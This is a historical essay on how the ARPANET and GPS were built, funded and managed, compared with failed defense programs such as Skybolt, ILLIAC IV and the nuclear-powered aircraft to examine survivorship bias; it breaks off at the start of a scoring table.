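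Twelve companies submitted proposals. IBM and Control Data, two leading computer makers, declined to bid because they thought the machines would cost far too much. Roberts recalls being told, "you're going to go broke, and we think you're crazy." AT&T, the national telephone company, also did not bid and doubted that packet switching would work in practice.

The finalists were Raytheon and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), Licklider's former employer. Roberts thought the two proposals were about equally good. According to History of Computer Communications' *Bolt Beranek and Newman*, he chose BBN the week before Christmas because it had a "tighter team," whereas Raytheon had many layers of managers and seemed less likely to keep to the schedule.

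The competition was open, but BBN had some advantages. Its team leader, Frank Heart, and several of his engineers had worked at Lincoln Laboratory, as Roberts had, and Roberts had consulted BBN's Robert Kahn while preparing the request. The Lincoln engineers had also connected computers to radars over telephone lines and knew how to write programs that kept up with incoming data, a rare skill that the job required. Personal acquaintance helped Roberts judge this skill, much as it had helped Levering Smith choose contractors for Polaris, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the competition contributed.

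BBN had also worked unusually hard on its bid. Five or six people spent three to six months on it, starting before ARPA issued the request. Severo Ornstein, who led the hardware design, estimated that the team did 90 percent of the design in that time. He worked on the bid even though he had doubted that the network would be of much use, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Beginning, There Was Arpanet* (1997).

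The contract was worth about $1 million, and work began on 2 January 1969. It called for four working IMPs by the end of the year, so anyone could check whether it had been fulfilled, whereas ARPA's two general aims had no defined end point.

### How the IMPs worked

To send data, a host gave its IMP a message of up to about 8,000 bits, addressed to another host. The IMP divided the message into packets of about 1,000 bits, which travelled from one IMP to the next. The last IMP put the message back together and delivered it.

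Telephone lines were noisy, so each IMP calculated a 24-bit **checksum** from the contents of every packet and sent it with the packet. The next IMP repeated the calculation and sent back an acknowledgment only if the results matched. If no acknowledgment arrived, the first IMP sent the packet again. A randomly garbled packet would pass this check only about once in 17 million times, because 24 bits can form 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, checksums.

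Each IMP chose routes itself, without direction from a central computer. It kept a table listing, for every other IMP, the line that seemed fastest and the estimated delay. Neighboring IMPs regularly exchanged these estimates and updated their tables, so information about broken or busy lines spread through the network.

The hosts were harder to connect because they came from different manufacturers and handled data in units of different lengths. BBN designed a standard connection that passed one bit at a time and could pause after any bit, so neither machine had to match the other's timing or unit length. Each site had to build the hardware and write the software that joined its host to this connection.

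ARPA's request assumed that the sites would also write some programs for their IMPs. Bolt Beranek and Newman's *Proposal* (1968) argued against this because hosts changed constantly and often broke down, and a mistake by one site's programmers could damage the whole network. If BBN had to understand every kind of host, the cost and difficulty would "skyrocket." The proposal compared the IMPs to telephone equipment, which was reliable partly because customers were not allowed to tamper with it. ARPA agreed to keep the sites' programs off the IMPs, which let a few engineers finish the machines without waiting for the sites to agree on anything.

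### Eight months to the first installation

BBN delivered the first IMP to UCLA on 30 August 1969, a little over eight months after winning the contract, according to *Looking Back at the ARPANET Effort Decades Later* (1995) by Dave Walden, one of the programmers. Within about a day, the IMP and UCLA's host computer were exchanging messages. The second IMP went to the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in October, and on the 29th a programmer at UCLA tried to log in to SRI's computer. He typed "L" and "O," and SRI's machine crashed on the "G." The University of California at Santa Barbara and the University of Utah had their IMPs by the end of the year, on schedule.

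About eight people did most of the work at BBN that year. Heart wanted everyone to understand the whole project, so the hardware engineers wrote programs and the programmers knew the hardware. They sat close together and talked about problems as they arose. Walden thinks the detailed proposal mattered a great deal, because it meant the team was in effect on its second round of design when the contract began.

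Soon after the award, ARPA decided that each IMP should serve up to four hosts instead of one. This worried BBN, according to History of Computer Communications, but the change turned out to be simple. BBN had no factory, so Honeywell built the IMPs from an existing Honeywell computer model, and BBN had to redo much of the wiring to connect them to other equipment. The machine also had a fault that could stop it after three or four days of running perfectly. BBN's engineers could not convince Honeywell that the fault existed until they built hardware to trigger it more often.

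A small expert team and a narrow task therefore both explain much of BBN's speed. BBN adapted an existing computer to do one job and did not have to make the hosts compatible with one another.

### The rest of the work

ARPA divided everything else among several organizations. AT&T supplied most of the lines, and one of its representatives coordinated the local telephone companies. This coordination worked very smoothly. The Network Analysis Corporation used computer models to find the cheapest arrangement of lines that would be fast and reliable enough. Heart thought the modeling was less useful than ARPA expected, because the network grew wherever a site was ready. UCLA ran a center that measured the network's performance.

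SRI ran an information center that was supposed to tell users what programs and data each site offered. Keeping these descriptions complete and up to date was nearly impossible, and by 1975 people usually had to ask the site directly. This was a weakness in a network meant for sharing resources.

Progress was slowest on the **host protocol**, the rules hosts used to communicate with each other. ARPA left this to the Network Working Group, an informal committee of researchers from the sites, which shared ideas in notes called Requests for Comments. In December 1969 the group showed Roberts its first protocol. He told them to "go back and get it right," because it could not support email. In August 1970 another ARPA official, Barry Wessler, ended some of the arguments by ordering the group to drop the more exotic features. The group did not publish the final version until January 1972, more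 than two years after the first IMP reached UCLA.

The IMPs and the protocol had the same sponsor and many of the same talented people around them, but Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) had one contract, one leader and a deadline for the IMPs, while the working group had to get many independent sites to agree on the protocol. The protocol was probably also a harder problem. BBN's history suggests that getting such different computers to communicate may have been the most difficult task in the whole program. The working group's informality had a benefit too, because the people who wrote the rules also had to use them.

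Roberts finally got the sites to move faster by promising a public demonstration at a conference in Washington in October 1972. They spent much of the year getting their software to work. Visitors could use computers across the country from a terminal in the hotel, and the demonstration persuaded many communications engineers that packet switching was practical.

### Growth, traffic and cost

The network soon outgrew the 19 sites in ARPA's original plan.

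| Date | Nodes | Packets sent between nodes per day |
|---|---|---|
| December 1969 | 4 | – |
| December 1970 | 13 | – |
| August 1972 | 29 | 0.7 million |
| September 1973 | 40 | 2.9 million |
| June 1974 | 46 | 3.1 million |
| July 1976 | 58 | 6.6 million |

In early 1973 traffic was growing tenfold every ten months, and Roberts predicted that the network would be full within nine months. Instead, growth slowed to a doubling every twenty months. BBN guessed that the popular hosts had run out of capacity before the network did.

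Costs were close to plan for the first two fiscal years, then rose as ARPA expanded the network. By July 1972 the original contract with Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) had grown from about $1 million to $7.3 million, according to BBN's *Interface Message Processors for the ARPA Computer Network* (1972). A second contract, for 1973 and 1974, was worth $6.7 million, according to BBN's 1974 report of the same title. The two contracts totaled about $14 million over six years, during which BBN also operated and maintained the network. That sum excludes the telephone lines, the other contractors and the hosts, which had cost much more than the network itself.

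The biggest surprise was how popular email became. It was not one of the original aims, though Roberts had insisted on it in 1969. Programs that used other programs at distant sites, which ARPA had also hoped for, caught on more slowly.

BBN concluded that the network had met both of its aims, but it was judging its own work. Baran and colleagues agreed that researchers were sharing resources effectively, but noted that nobody closely monitored how people used the hosts. The evidence that the network worked is therefore much better than the evidence that it made research more productive.

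BBN credited the success partly to strong technical management and partly to unusual freedom. The work was unclassified, the network did not have to connect to older systems, and its users paid nothing for many years. ARPA also funded both the network and its first users, so it could ask them to be patient. For example, tests in 1970 found a flaw that could halt the whole network. BBN asked the sites to avoid the kind of use that triggered it, and they did for many months while BBN worked on a solution.

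### The transfer to the Defense Communications Agency

The network's success made it a burden to ARPA. By 1972 so many people depended on it that BBN could test its fix for the flaw only on Tuesday mornings, and making the new software stable took about two and a half months. ARPA was a research agency and was not supposed to run a communications service. Outsiders kept asking to join, and IPTO's small staff spent much of its time deciding who could use which computers.

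ARPA originally planned to hand the network to a common carrier, a company that sells communications to the public. In 1973 it paid Baran's consulting firm about $119,000 to study how to do this. Baran and colleagues found that the network was not an attractive business. It had no nodes in New York, Chicago or Texas, and its IMPs used ten-year-old technology. They thought a company might want it if the price was low enough and ARPA paid enough for the service. But they also thought it would be wrong for ARPA to use its money to set up one firm, which might become a monopoly. They recommended gradually moving the service part of the network into a nonprofit consortium of packet-switching companies, while ARPA kept a separate network for experiments.

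On 1 July 1975 ARPA transferred management of the whole 57-node network to the Defense Communications Agency, another part of the Pentagon. The agency was to run it for three years, or longer if no military network could replace it, and to allow only government business on it. It charged the organizations that used the network for the cost of running it. BBN went on doing the daily work under contract, so the government's role was still mainly to manage the network rather than operate it.

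ARPA failed to sell its network, but it had trained the people and published the designs that let others build their own. BBN arranged the financing for a new company, Telenet, which sold packet-switched communications to the public, and Roberts became its president. By 1981 Telenet served about eighty American cities.

### How the ARPANET differed from the internet

The ARPANET was a single network, with compatible IMPs and one contractor to run them. The internet joins many separate networks that different organizations own and operate. The ARPANET's host protocol was unsuitable for joining networks because it was designed for IMPs that almost never lost a message, so it gave the hosts no way to resend a lost one. From 1973 Robert Kahn, who had moved from BBN to ARPA, and Vinton Cerf of Stanford designed a new protocol, TCP, that could work across different networks. In 1981 ARPA was planning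 to replace the old protocol with TCP throughout the ARPANET by January 1983.

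## How GPS was designed and survived its budget fights, 1973 to 1995

ARPA funded both the ARPANET and its first users, so it could insist that they cooperate. GPS had a harder start because the Air Force, Navy and Army would all use it, but none was eager to pay for a system the others would share. When the Pentagon approved the program in December 1973, it planned to have 24 satellites working by August 1985. The system did not become fully operational until 1995.

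### How a receiver finds its position

Each GPS satellite broadcasts a radio signal that contains the time and the data for calculating the satellite's position. A receiver works out how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that time by the speed of light to get the distance. If every clock were perfect, the distances to three satellites would be enough to find latitude, longitude and altitude.

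Receivers do not have perfect clocks. Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a microsecond, so a clock that is off by one microsecond makes every measured distance wrong by about 300 meters. A quartz clock that runs fast by only one part in a million gains a microsecond every second.

The solution is to treat the clock error as another unknown:

measured range = true distance + (speed of light × receiver's clock error)

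For a satellite at position (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) and a receiver at (x, y, z), this becomes:

Rᵢ = √[(xᵢ − x)² + (yᵢ − y)² + (zᵢ − z)²] + c·b

Here Rᵢ is the measured range, c is the speed of light and b is the amount by which the receiver's clock is ahead. The four unknowns are x, y, z and b, so the receiver needs four satellites.

A simpler case shows why this works. A car is on a straight road between two transmitters 100 kilometers apart. Its receiver measures 40.3 kilometers to one transmitter and 60.3 to the other, for a total that is 0.6 kilometers too long. The clock error affects both measurements equally, so each must be 0.3 kilometers too long. The car is therefore 40 kilometers from the first transmitter, and its clock is one microsecond fast.

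This method requires the satellites' clocks to agree, because an error in only one of them would not cancel out. The satellites therefore carry atomic clocks, and the receivers can use cheap quartz ones. Bradford Parkinson, the Air Force colonel who first ran the program, and Powers argue in *The Origins of GPS, and the Pioneers Who Launched the System* that nobody could have made an inexpensive receiver if each one had needed an atomic clock.

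All the satellites broadcast on the same frequencies. Each repeats its own code, a sequence of ones and zeros that looks random, and the receiver finds the signal's delay by matching the incoming code against its own copy. The codes must not resemble one another, or delayed copies of themselves. In 1967, Robert Gold, a mathematician at the electronics company Magnavox, found a way to choose such codes.

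### Three earlier systems

Transit, the first satellite navigation system, grew out of a discovery at the Applied Physics Laboratory. William Guier and George Weiffenbach found that they could calculate Sputnik's orbit from the changing frequency of its signal as it passed. Their colleague Frank McClure realized that the method would also work in reverse, so a navigator who knew a satellite's orbit could calculate his own position. Transit fixes were accurate to about 25 meters, which was good enough for submarines, but the system was unsuitable for aircraft. A fix took 10 to 16 minutes, was possible only every few hours and did not give altitude, and an error of one knot in the user's speed shifted the result by about 370 meters.

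Roger Easton started the second system, Timation, at the Naval Research Laboratory in 1964. Timation put very stable clocks in satellites. The first two satellites, launched in 1967 and 1969, carried quartz clocks, which drifted because of temperature changes and radiation from the Sun.

The Air Force and the Aerospace Corporation worked on a third system, Program 621B. In 1966 James Woodford and Hideyoshi Nakamura of Aerospace compared the possible ways of navigating by satellite in a secret study. They noted that a user who measured the distances to four satellites would not need an atomic clock. The program then tested receivers in New Mexico, using transmitters on the ground and on a balloon in place of satellites. Parkinson and Powers say these tests achieved an accuracy of 5 meters. *The Global Positioning System: Assessing National Policies* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a RAND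 study for the White House, gives a figure of a hundredth of a mile, or about 16 meters.

The weak point of 621B was its orbits. It needed 16 satellites in four regional clusters, all very high above the Earth, and it covered the polar regions poorly. To save money, the Air Force also proposed a demonstration in which the satellites would only relay signals from the ground, which an enemy could easily jam.

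The Army had its own proposal. In 1968 the Pentagon set up a committee to coordinate the services, but they were still arguing four years later.

### The rejected proposal and the Labor Day redesign

In April 1973 the Deputy Secretary of Defense, William Clements, ordered the services to combine their work in one program under the Air Force. Parkinson, who had been running 621B since the previous winter, presented a plan to the Pentagon's acquisition review council on 17 August. The council turned it down. Pace and colleagues say the plan repackaged the Air Force's own system instead of proposing a truly joint program. Malcolm Currie, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told Parkinson to come back with a design that used the best ideas from every service.

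Over the Labor Day weekend, Parkinson gathered about a dozen people at the Pentagon, all Air Force officers except for three Aerospace engineers. By his account, they kept 621B's coded signal and its use of four satellites, adopted Transit's use of two frequencies to correct for delays in the upper atmosphere, and dropped the relay satellites in favor of atomic clocks in orbit. They also replaced the regional clusters with lower orbits similar to those the Navy had proposed. Each satellite would circle the Earth in 11 hours and 58 minutes, exactly twice per rotation of the planet, so that it passed over the same test range every day. The Pentagon approved the new plan in mid-December.

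Using atomic clocks was a gamble because none had yet flown in space, although Parkinson thought the Navy's work had made the risk fairly low. When the Navy launched two in July 1974, the satellite's temperature varied so much that nobody could judge how well they worked. The program had also ordered a backup clock from Rockwell, the satellite contractor, which developed it with Efratom, a small German company. The backup was ready for the first GPS launch in February 1978. The Navy's own clock first flew on the fourth GPS satellite and failed after 12 hours, although later versions worked very well. As with the upper stage of the Polaris A2, paying for a second design protected the program.

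### The dispute over who invented GPS

Parkinson and Roger Easton have both been credited with inventing GPS. Parkinson and Powers base much of their case against Easton on the patent he applied for in 1970. It describes finding a position in two dimensions, requires the user to have a very stable clock, and uses a different kind of signal from GPS. They argue that this signal would have made satellites sharing a frequency interfere with one another.

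Roger Easton's son Richard gives the other side in *Was GPS invented at “Lonely Halls”?*, pointing to a Timation plan from 1971, a year after the patent application. A drawing in the plan shows an airplane receiving signals from four satellites. The plan called for 27 satellites in eight-hour orbits, carrying precise clocks, and included a coded signal as well as the Navy's own type of signal.

Richard Easton also doubts that the Labor Day meeting settled the design. A Pentagon paper dated 4 September apparently still listed three options, all with relay satellites, though he does not have the paper and infers its contents from a later addendum. Another paper, from late November, still included the Air Force's orbits as a possibility. Veterans of the Naval Research Laboratory say that Parkinson met Roger Easton at a motel over the Labor Day weekend and that a colleague of Easton's offered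 Parkinson the Timation design.

The 1971 plan is good evidence that the Navy had more to offer by 1973 than the patent shows. But the Air Force's study had described using four satellites five years before that plan, and 621B had tested the coded signal. The Navy mainly contributed the orbits and the development of clocks for space. Pace and colleagues divide the credit in much the same way. So did Parkinson's commander, General Kenneth Schultz, who wrote to Easton in February 1974 that GPS was a "coalescence" of Navy and Air Force ideas.

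### The Joint Program Office

The program office in El Segundo was even smaller than the one for Polaris. In early 1974 it had about 30 officers and 25 Aerospace staff, according to *The Origins of GPS, Fighting to Survive* (Parkinson and Powers, 2010). General Schultz had let Parkinson recruit the officers he wanted. All of them had advanced engineering degrees, and nearly all had developed hardware or tested guidance systems. The Navy, Army, Marine Corps and Defense Mapping Agency each sent a deputy, and Parkinson gave them real responsibilities instead of treating them as liaisons.

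The office was its own systems integrator. Schultz had expected Parkinson to hire a company for this job and, by Parkinson's account, almost fired him for suggesting otherwise. Parkinson persuaded him that the satellites, ground stations and receivers were connected mainly by radio signals, so an office that defined those signals could make the parts work together. This was probably easier than integrating Polaris, whose missile had to fit inside a submarine.

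Parkinson summed up the mission on an office sign with two goals, to "drop 5 bombs in the same hole" and to build a cheap navigation set. The goals were clear enough to guide the engineers, although they did not specify which aircraft would drop the bombs or who would buy the sets.

The contracts rewarded good results, including satellite performance in orbit. Such terms were unusual at the time, but Parkinson shared a ride to work with the head of the procurement office, who approved almost all of them. The first ten satellites lasted an average of 7.6 years. At that rate, a constellation of 24 needs about three replacements a year. It would need eight if each satellite lasted three years. Parkinson and Powers credit the long lives to backup components, carefully selected parts and thorough testing, so it is hard to say how much the incentives added.

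The incentives to control costs were weaker. The government would pay 80 percent of any satellite costs above the target, up to a ceiling, according to *Status of the NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (Staats, 1978), a report to Congress by the head of its auditing agency, GAO. If the satellites cost $10 million more than the target, Rockwell would lose only $2 million.

### Why the first phase cost twice the estimate

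Parkinson and Powers say the office kept cost increases to a minimum by never changing its requirements for the satellite. Even so, the cost estimate for the program's first phase, which was meant to prove that the idea worked, more than doubled in four years.

| First-phase cost | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Estimate in December 1973 | 177.9 |
| Added work | 158.9 |
| Cost increases at the 1977 restructuring | 59.0 |
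| Changes in expected inflation | 3.5 |
| Estimate in October 1977 | 399.3 |

These figures from Staats do not really contradict Parkinson, because most of the increase came from added work, such as buying extra satellites and developing alternative receivers. That category is a little misleading because it includes $19.8 million the office was holding in reserve for expected cost growth, but even without the reserve, added work accounts for more than 60 percent of the increase.

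Some of the extra work helped the program survive. In 1974 the Navy wanted to upgrade Transit so that it could track test flights of its new Trident missile. Parkinson and two colleagues proposed using GPS instead, and the Pentagon agreed after three briefings. The decision moved $66 million from the Navy to GPS, which paid for more satellites when the program had no approved spares. It also gave the managers of Trident, an important Navy program, a reason to want GPS to succeed, though they were unhappy to lose the money. Sapolsky describes similar co-optation in Polaris.

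The program also had technical problems. Receivers and ground equipment arrived late, and in early 1977 the office ordered contractors to stop some work to stay within its budget. Staats also found poor workmanship in parts of the satellites. But early tests of the receivers went better than planned. On one flight in November 1977, the average error was 2.66 meters, against a goal of 12 to 20 meters. At this stage, only one of the signals came from a satellite, and ground transmitters provided the rest.

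### A program without a customer

GPS began without a request from the people who would use it. In 1978 Staats found that the services had set hardly any specific operational requirements for it. The Strategic Air Command had been expected to take 600 of the first 1,000 low-cost receivers, but it decided not to install them, so the Pentagon dropped the whole order.

GAO's *The NAVSTAR Global Positioning System* (1979) was more critical. The Pentagon predicted 27,000 military users, but GAO could not trace them to particular missions or weapons. Defense officials had told the Senate that GPS could save more than $200 million a year by replacing other navigation systems, but could not produce documents to support this. Meanwhile, the services were paying to improve four of the systems GPS was supposed to replace. The official cost estimate of $1.7 billion left out replacement satellites, Space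 Shuttle launches and most of the receivers. GAO put the total at more than $4.25 billion.

The services had understandable reasons to hesitate. They did not know what a receiver would cost or whether the Pentagon would finish the system, and many preferred equipment that did not depend on outside signals. GPS also left less money for aircraft and ships. Parkinson and Powers say the Air Force generally opposed deploying GPS even after tests from 1978 to 1980 showed how accurately it could guide bombs.

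Currie was the program's most important patron in its early years. He held the third-highest position in the Pentagon and could force the services to provide money. In the spring of 1973 he was flying to Los Angeles most weekends because his family was moving, and he needed official business there. After a few weeks Schultz ran out of other things to show him and sent him to Parkinson, who spent an afternoon explaining 621B in a small cubicle. One general was so angry about Parkinson's access to Currie that he scolded Parkinson in a Pentagon corridor.

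### Cuts and attempts at cancellation

The program took deep cuts despite high-level support. In 1979, the year the Pentagon approved full-scale development, the Office of the Secretary of Defense cut about $500 million, or roughly 30 percent, from the program's budget for 1981 to 1986. GAO's *NAVSTAR Should Improve the Effectiveness of Military Missions* (1980) still reported a plan for 24 satellites by September 1987. In 1982 the Pentagon approved a reduction to 18, plus three spares. The program also gave up some of the satellites' protection against nuclear and laser attack.

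GAO studied the smaller system in late 1982 and reported that the reduction had loosened the accuracy requirement from 10 meters to 16 and would leave users at some places on Earth without adequate coverage twice a day, for about ten minutes at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said it would need at least 24 satellites before it could approve GPS as an aircraft's only navigation system.

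GPS also nearly lost all its funding. Pace and colleagues report that the program was "zeroed out" from 1980 through 1982, and that the Office of the Secretary of Defense restored the money. Parkinson and Powers give much of the credit to Steve Gilbert, an Air Force colonel and former deputy to Parkinson who represented GPS in that office. They think GPS would almost certainly never have happened without him. Their assessment may be generous to an old colleague, but Pace and colleagues also think the office's support helped the program survive. By late 1982, GAO saw no reason to doubt the Pentagon's commitment to funding GPS.

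GPS therefore had a protected budget only in a limited sense. The office that rescued it had also made the largest cut. Its supporters could keep the program alive but could not give it the priority that Burke had secured for Polaris. GPS succeeded without steady funding, but it did so later and had a worse design for several years.

Low priority also made the program vulnerable to accidents. The Pentagon planned to launch the operational satellites on the Space Shuttle and did not consider GPS critical enough for a backup rocket. GAO warned about the lack of a backup in its 1982 study. The loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 delayed the next generation of satellites by about two years, until the program could switch to Delta II rockets. In 1988 the Air Force went back to 24 satellites, including three spares, because 18 were not enough.

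### Civilian users and full operation

Civilian access to GPS was already policy when President Reagan, who is popularly credited with it, offered the system to civilian aircraft in September 1983. In his April 1973 memo, Clements had told the program to consider civilian needs. The design approved that December included an open signal, and the Pentagon announced a policy of civilian access in 1981. Reagan's offer, which would take effect once GPS was working, came two weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed into Soviet airspace. Weeden found no written directive that changed the policy, and Reagan's statement mattered mainly because officials could point to it in later arguments.

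Civil aviation showed little interest in GPS at first. When Parkinson asked the FAA to send a deputy to his office, a senior FAA official replied, "We don't want GPS, we don't need GPS." Surveyors adopted it much sooner. They did not need a complete system because they could wait for enough satellites to pass overhead, and GPS cut the cost of a survey to between a tenth and a fifth of the previous figure. In 1984 a federal agency published draft standards for using GPS data in surveys, which helped the market grow. Sales to surveyors then funded the development of better receivers and kept manufacturers in business while satellite launches were delayed by a lack of rockets.

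In 1982 the Pentagon still hoped to recover some of its costs by charging civilians. It never charged them, and in 1991 the United States promised the world free service for at least ten years. From March 1990, however, the military deliberately added errors to the free signal, a practice called selective availability that limited civilian accuracy to about 100 meters. The Department of Transportation then began developing a system that could correct these errors for aircraft while the military was still adding them. The Pentagon stopped adding the errors in May 2000.

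The Gulf War of 1990 and 1991 removed most of the military's remaining doubts about GPS. The 16 satellites then in orbit let soldiers find their way across a desert with few roads or landmarks. The Pentagon had so few military receivers that it bought thousands from commercial manufacturers and turned off selective availability so that its troops could get accurate positions. Almost 90 percent of the receivers used in the war were commercial models, supplied by a civilian market that the program had allowed to develop.

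The 24th satellite of the operational series went into orbit in March 1994. By then, a new control center in Colorado was running the constellation. GPS reached full operation in April 1995, almost ten years behind its original schedule. The government had spent about $8.3 billion on it, including launches, military receivers and the satellites' sensors for detecting nuclear explosions.

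## Failed programs of the same decades and the problem of survivorship bias

GPS took about 21 years to reach full operation instead of the 12 the Pentagon had planned, and its first phase cost more than twice the original estimate. Most American weapon programs of the 1950s and 1960s also arrived late and cost far more than expected, whether or not they eventually worked, and some never produced anything useful. An explanation of why the four programs succeeded is therefore of little use unless it also distinguishes them from the programs that failed.

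### How far programs usually missed their estimates

The best-known study of the period, Peck and Scherer's *The Weapons Acquisition Process* (1962), came out of a three-year project at Harvard Business School and includes detailed histories of twelve weapon programs and seven commercial products. On average, the weapons cost about 3.2 times their original estimates to develop and took 36 percent longer than planned. Programs with longer delays also tended to have larger cost overruns. Williamson gives a correlation of 0.57 between the two in weapons programs, so delays statistically account for about a third of the variation in overruns.

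Marshall and Meckling studied the same period at the RAND Corporation, which advised the Air Force, in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962). For 22 aircraft and missiles, they calculated a **cost factor** by dividing the latest estimate of production cost by the earliest, so a factor of 3 means that the estimate tripled. Two analysts separately adjusted the figures for inflation and for changes in the number of weapons ordered. Technical experts then sorted the programs by how large an advance each had attempted.

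| Technical advance | Average cost factor, first analyst | Average cost factor, second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| All 22 programs | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Costs rose by an average of 220 or 140 percent across all 22 programs. (Marshall and Meckling give 240 to 300 percent in their text, which does not match their table.) Missile costs rose most, by an average factor of 6.4 or 4.1, while those of cargo and tanker planes, which mostly used existing parts, rose by an average factor of only 1.2.

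In the worst case, the unadjusted cost of each missile rose to 57.6 times the first estimate. Much of the increase came from inflation and changes in the size of the order, and the adjusted factor is 14.7 or 6.4. According to *Defense Industrial Base* (2011), a study by the defense think tank CSBA, Marshall later recalled that the missile was probably the Snark, an unmanned jet meant to carry a nuclear warhead to the Soviet Union. The Air Force declared its only Snark squadron operational in early 1961 and disbanded it within months because ballistic missiles had made the Snark obsolete.

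Marshall and Meckling also found dates for ten of the systems. On average, these took about one and a half times as long as planned and entered service two years late. GPS did somewhat worse, taking about 1.8 times as long as planned.

The weapons themselves came much closer to what the military had asked for, although most fell short in some way, often in reliability. The services treated performance requirements as nearly fixed, so when a program ran into trouble, they let the cost rise or the date slip. The Navy did the opposite with Polaris in late 1957, accepting a shorter range and lower reliability to have a missile by 1960. Polaris arrived early partly because its managers made this trade, which other programs rarely did.

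The estimates were usually too low because the people making them wanted approval. Contractors wanted the work, the services wanted money from Congress, and neither faced much of a penalty for being wrong. *A History of Thought in Defense Acquisition* (Lofgren, 2017) describes how companies could "buy in" with a low bid and then have the government reimburse the overrun. In 1960 more than three-quarters of missile contracts paid the contractor's costs plus a fixed fee. There may also be a psychological cause. *Cognitive-Technical Scheduling* (Pickar and Franck, 2026) argues that defense officials present each new program as unprecedented and so ignore how long similar ones took.

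A later RAND study, *A Methodology for Cost Factor Comparison and Prediction* (Harman and Henrichsen, 1970), compared fifteen programs from the 1960s with those of the 1950s. It found that longer and more ambitious programs usually had higher cost factors. The typical program of the 1960s overran by somewhat less, but it was also shorter and less ambitious. Among programs of similar length and difficulty, overruns were about the same in both decades.

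*The Impact of the Packard Commission's Recommendations on Reducing Cost Overruns*, by Christensen, Searle and Vickery, cites a much lower average of 20 percent for 197 defense programs between 1960 and 1990. Much of the gap probably comes from which estimate is used as the baseline. Marshall and Meckling used the earliest estimate they could find, whereas the 20 percent figure comes from official reports that usually measure growth from the start of full-scale development, when engineers know much more about what they are building.

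None of these studies gives the share of programs that succeeded, which would depend on what counts as success. Cancellation is only one way to fail. CSBA's *Why Major Acquisition Programs Fail* defines success as meeting preset goals for performance, time and cost. By this standard, GPS and most of the weapons of the 1950s failed. Below, a program counts as a success if it eventually produced something that people used for its intended purpose. This looser standard fits the way people talk about the four successes.

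### Skybolt and Polaris

Skybolt was a nuclear ballistic missile that a bomber would release in flight, about 1,000 miles from its target. Douglas Aircraft began work on it for the Air Force in 1959. Britain was so confident in Skybolt that it gave up its own land-based missile in 1960 and planned to arm its bombers with the American one.

The first five test launches failed. President Kennedy canceled the program in December 1962, when he expected the whole force to cost about $2.5 billion. The first successful launch came that month, too late to change his decision.

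Polaris, like Skybolt, failed most of its early tests, and apparently nobody considered canceling it, so the test failures do not explain why only Skybolt was canceled. In 1958 the United States had no other missile that could hide at sea. By late 1962 it had Polaris submarines on patrol and the first Minuteman missiles in underground silos. Neither depended, as Skybolt did, on a bomber that could be destroyed on the ground. Secretary of Defense McNamara thought Skybolt would add little to them.

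Skybolt therefore failed partly because Polaris had succeeded, so the two are an imperfect comparison. A government that pays for several ways of doing the same job should expect to cancel some of them, even if their managers are competent. The Air Force might well have made Skybolt work with more time.

### The Manned Orbiting Laboratory and Apollo

The Manned Orbiting Laboratory was a small space station in which two Air Force officers would spend about a month at a time. The Pentagon announced it in December 1963 as a way to find out what military crews could usefully do in space. But it became a reconnaissance program, and the officers were to operate a very large camera aimed at the Soviet Union and other countries.

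President Johnson approved full development in August 1965, at an expected cost of $1.5 billion. The program's only launch, in November 1966, carried a mock-up of the station. By 1969 the program had spent about $1.5 billion, and the first crewed flight had slipped from 1968 to 1972. The Nixon administration canceled it on 10 June 1969, forty days before Apollo 11 landed on the Moon.

Both programs had experienced contractors and most of the necessary technology, and the Air Force planned to use a modified version of NASA's Gemini capsule. But the Vietnam War was taking up much of the Pentagon's budget, and uncrewed satellites, which needed no life support or way to bring a crew home, were taking better and better photographs. Uncrewed spacecraft could do most of what the Air Force wanted from its station, whereas Apollo needed a crew because Kennedy had promised to land a person on the Moon.

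### ILLIAC IV and the ARPANET

The ILLIAC IV supercomputer is the closest comparison to the ARPANET, because IPTO, ARPA's computing office, paid for both in the same years. IPTO hired the University of Illinois in 1966 to develop the machine under Daniel Slotnick, and the Burroughs company built it. Ordinary computers carried out one instruction at a time on one set of numbers, but ILLIAC IV was supposed to have 256 processors carrying out the same instruction on different numbers at once, for a total of up to a billion operations a second.

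Burroughs built only 64 of the processors, and the expected cost rose from about $8 million to $31 million. The cost per processor therefore rose more than fifteenfold, from about $31,000 to $484,000. The machine reached a NASA research center in California in 1972, but it did not work reliably until about 1975.

The main cause was that the design relied on chips that did not exist yet. Each was meant to hold many more circuits than earlier chips, and Texas Instruments could not make them work in time. Burroughs had to use simpler chips, which took up more space and left no room for the memory it had planned. For the ARPANET, by contrast, Bolt Beranek and Newman adapted a computer that Honeywell already sold and had to deliver only four machines at first. ARPA could have stopped there if the machines had not worked.

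ILLIAC IV arrived late and smaller than agreed, but it had some value as research. Scientists used it until the early 1980s, many of them over the ARPANET, and it gave researchers early experience in programming many processors at once.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The nuclear-powered aircraft is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the usual explanation, because it had a simple aim and fifteen years of funding. The Air Force began studying the idea in 1946. The jet engines would heat air with a reactor instead of burning fuel, so that a bomber could fly for days.

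The trouble was that the crew needed heavy shielding from the reactor's radiation, and the weight made it hard to design an aircraft that could fly fast enough to be useful. General Electric worked on an engine that passed air directly through the reactor, while Pratt & Whitney worked on one that used liquid metal to carry the heat. In 1956 a reactor ran a jet engine on the ground in Idaho. Between 1955 and 1957 a converted bomber carried a small reactor on test flights to study the shielding, but the reactor never powered the aircraft.

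The program had loyal supporters on the congressional committee for atomic energy. In December 1958, *Aviation Week* strengthened their case by wrongly reporting that the Soviet Union was already testing a nuclear-powered bomber. Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, saying that after fifteen years and about $1 billion, a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect. By then, tanker planes could refuel ordinary bombers in the air and ballistic missiles could reach their targets in about half an hour.

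### Scoring the four conditions

The table below shows which of the four conditions each program had. "Team" means the government office and the few people it relied on for the central design. The budget mark covers only the years before any decision to cancel, because otherwise every canceled program would fail by definition.

| Program | Outcome | Clear mission | Small expert team | Protected budget | Close partnership |
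|---|---|---|---|---|---|
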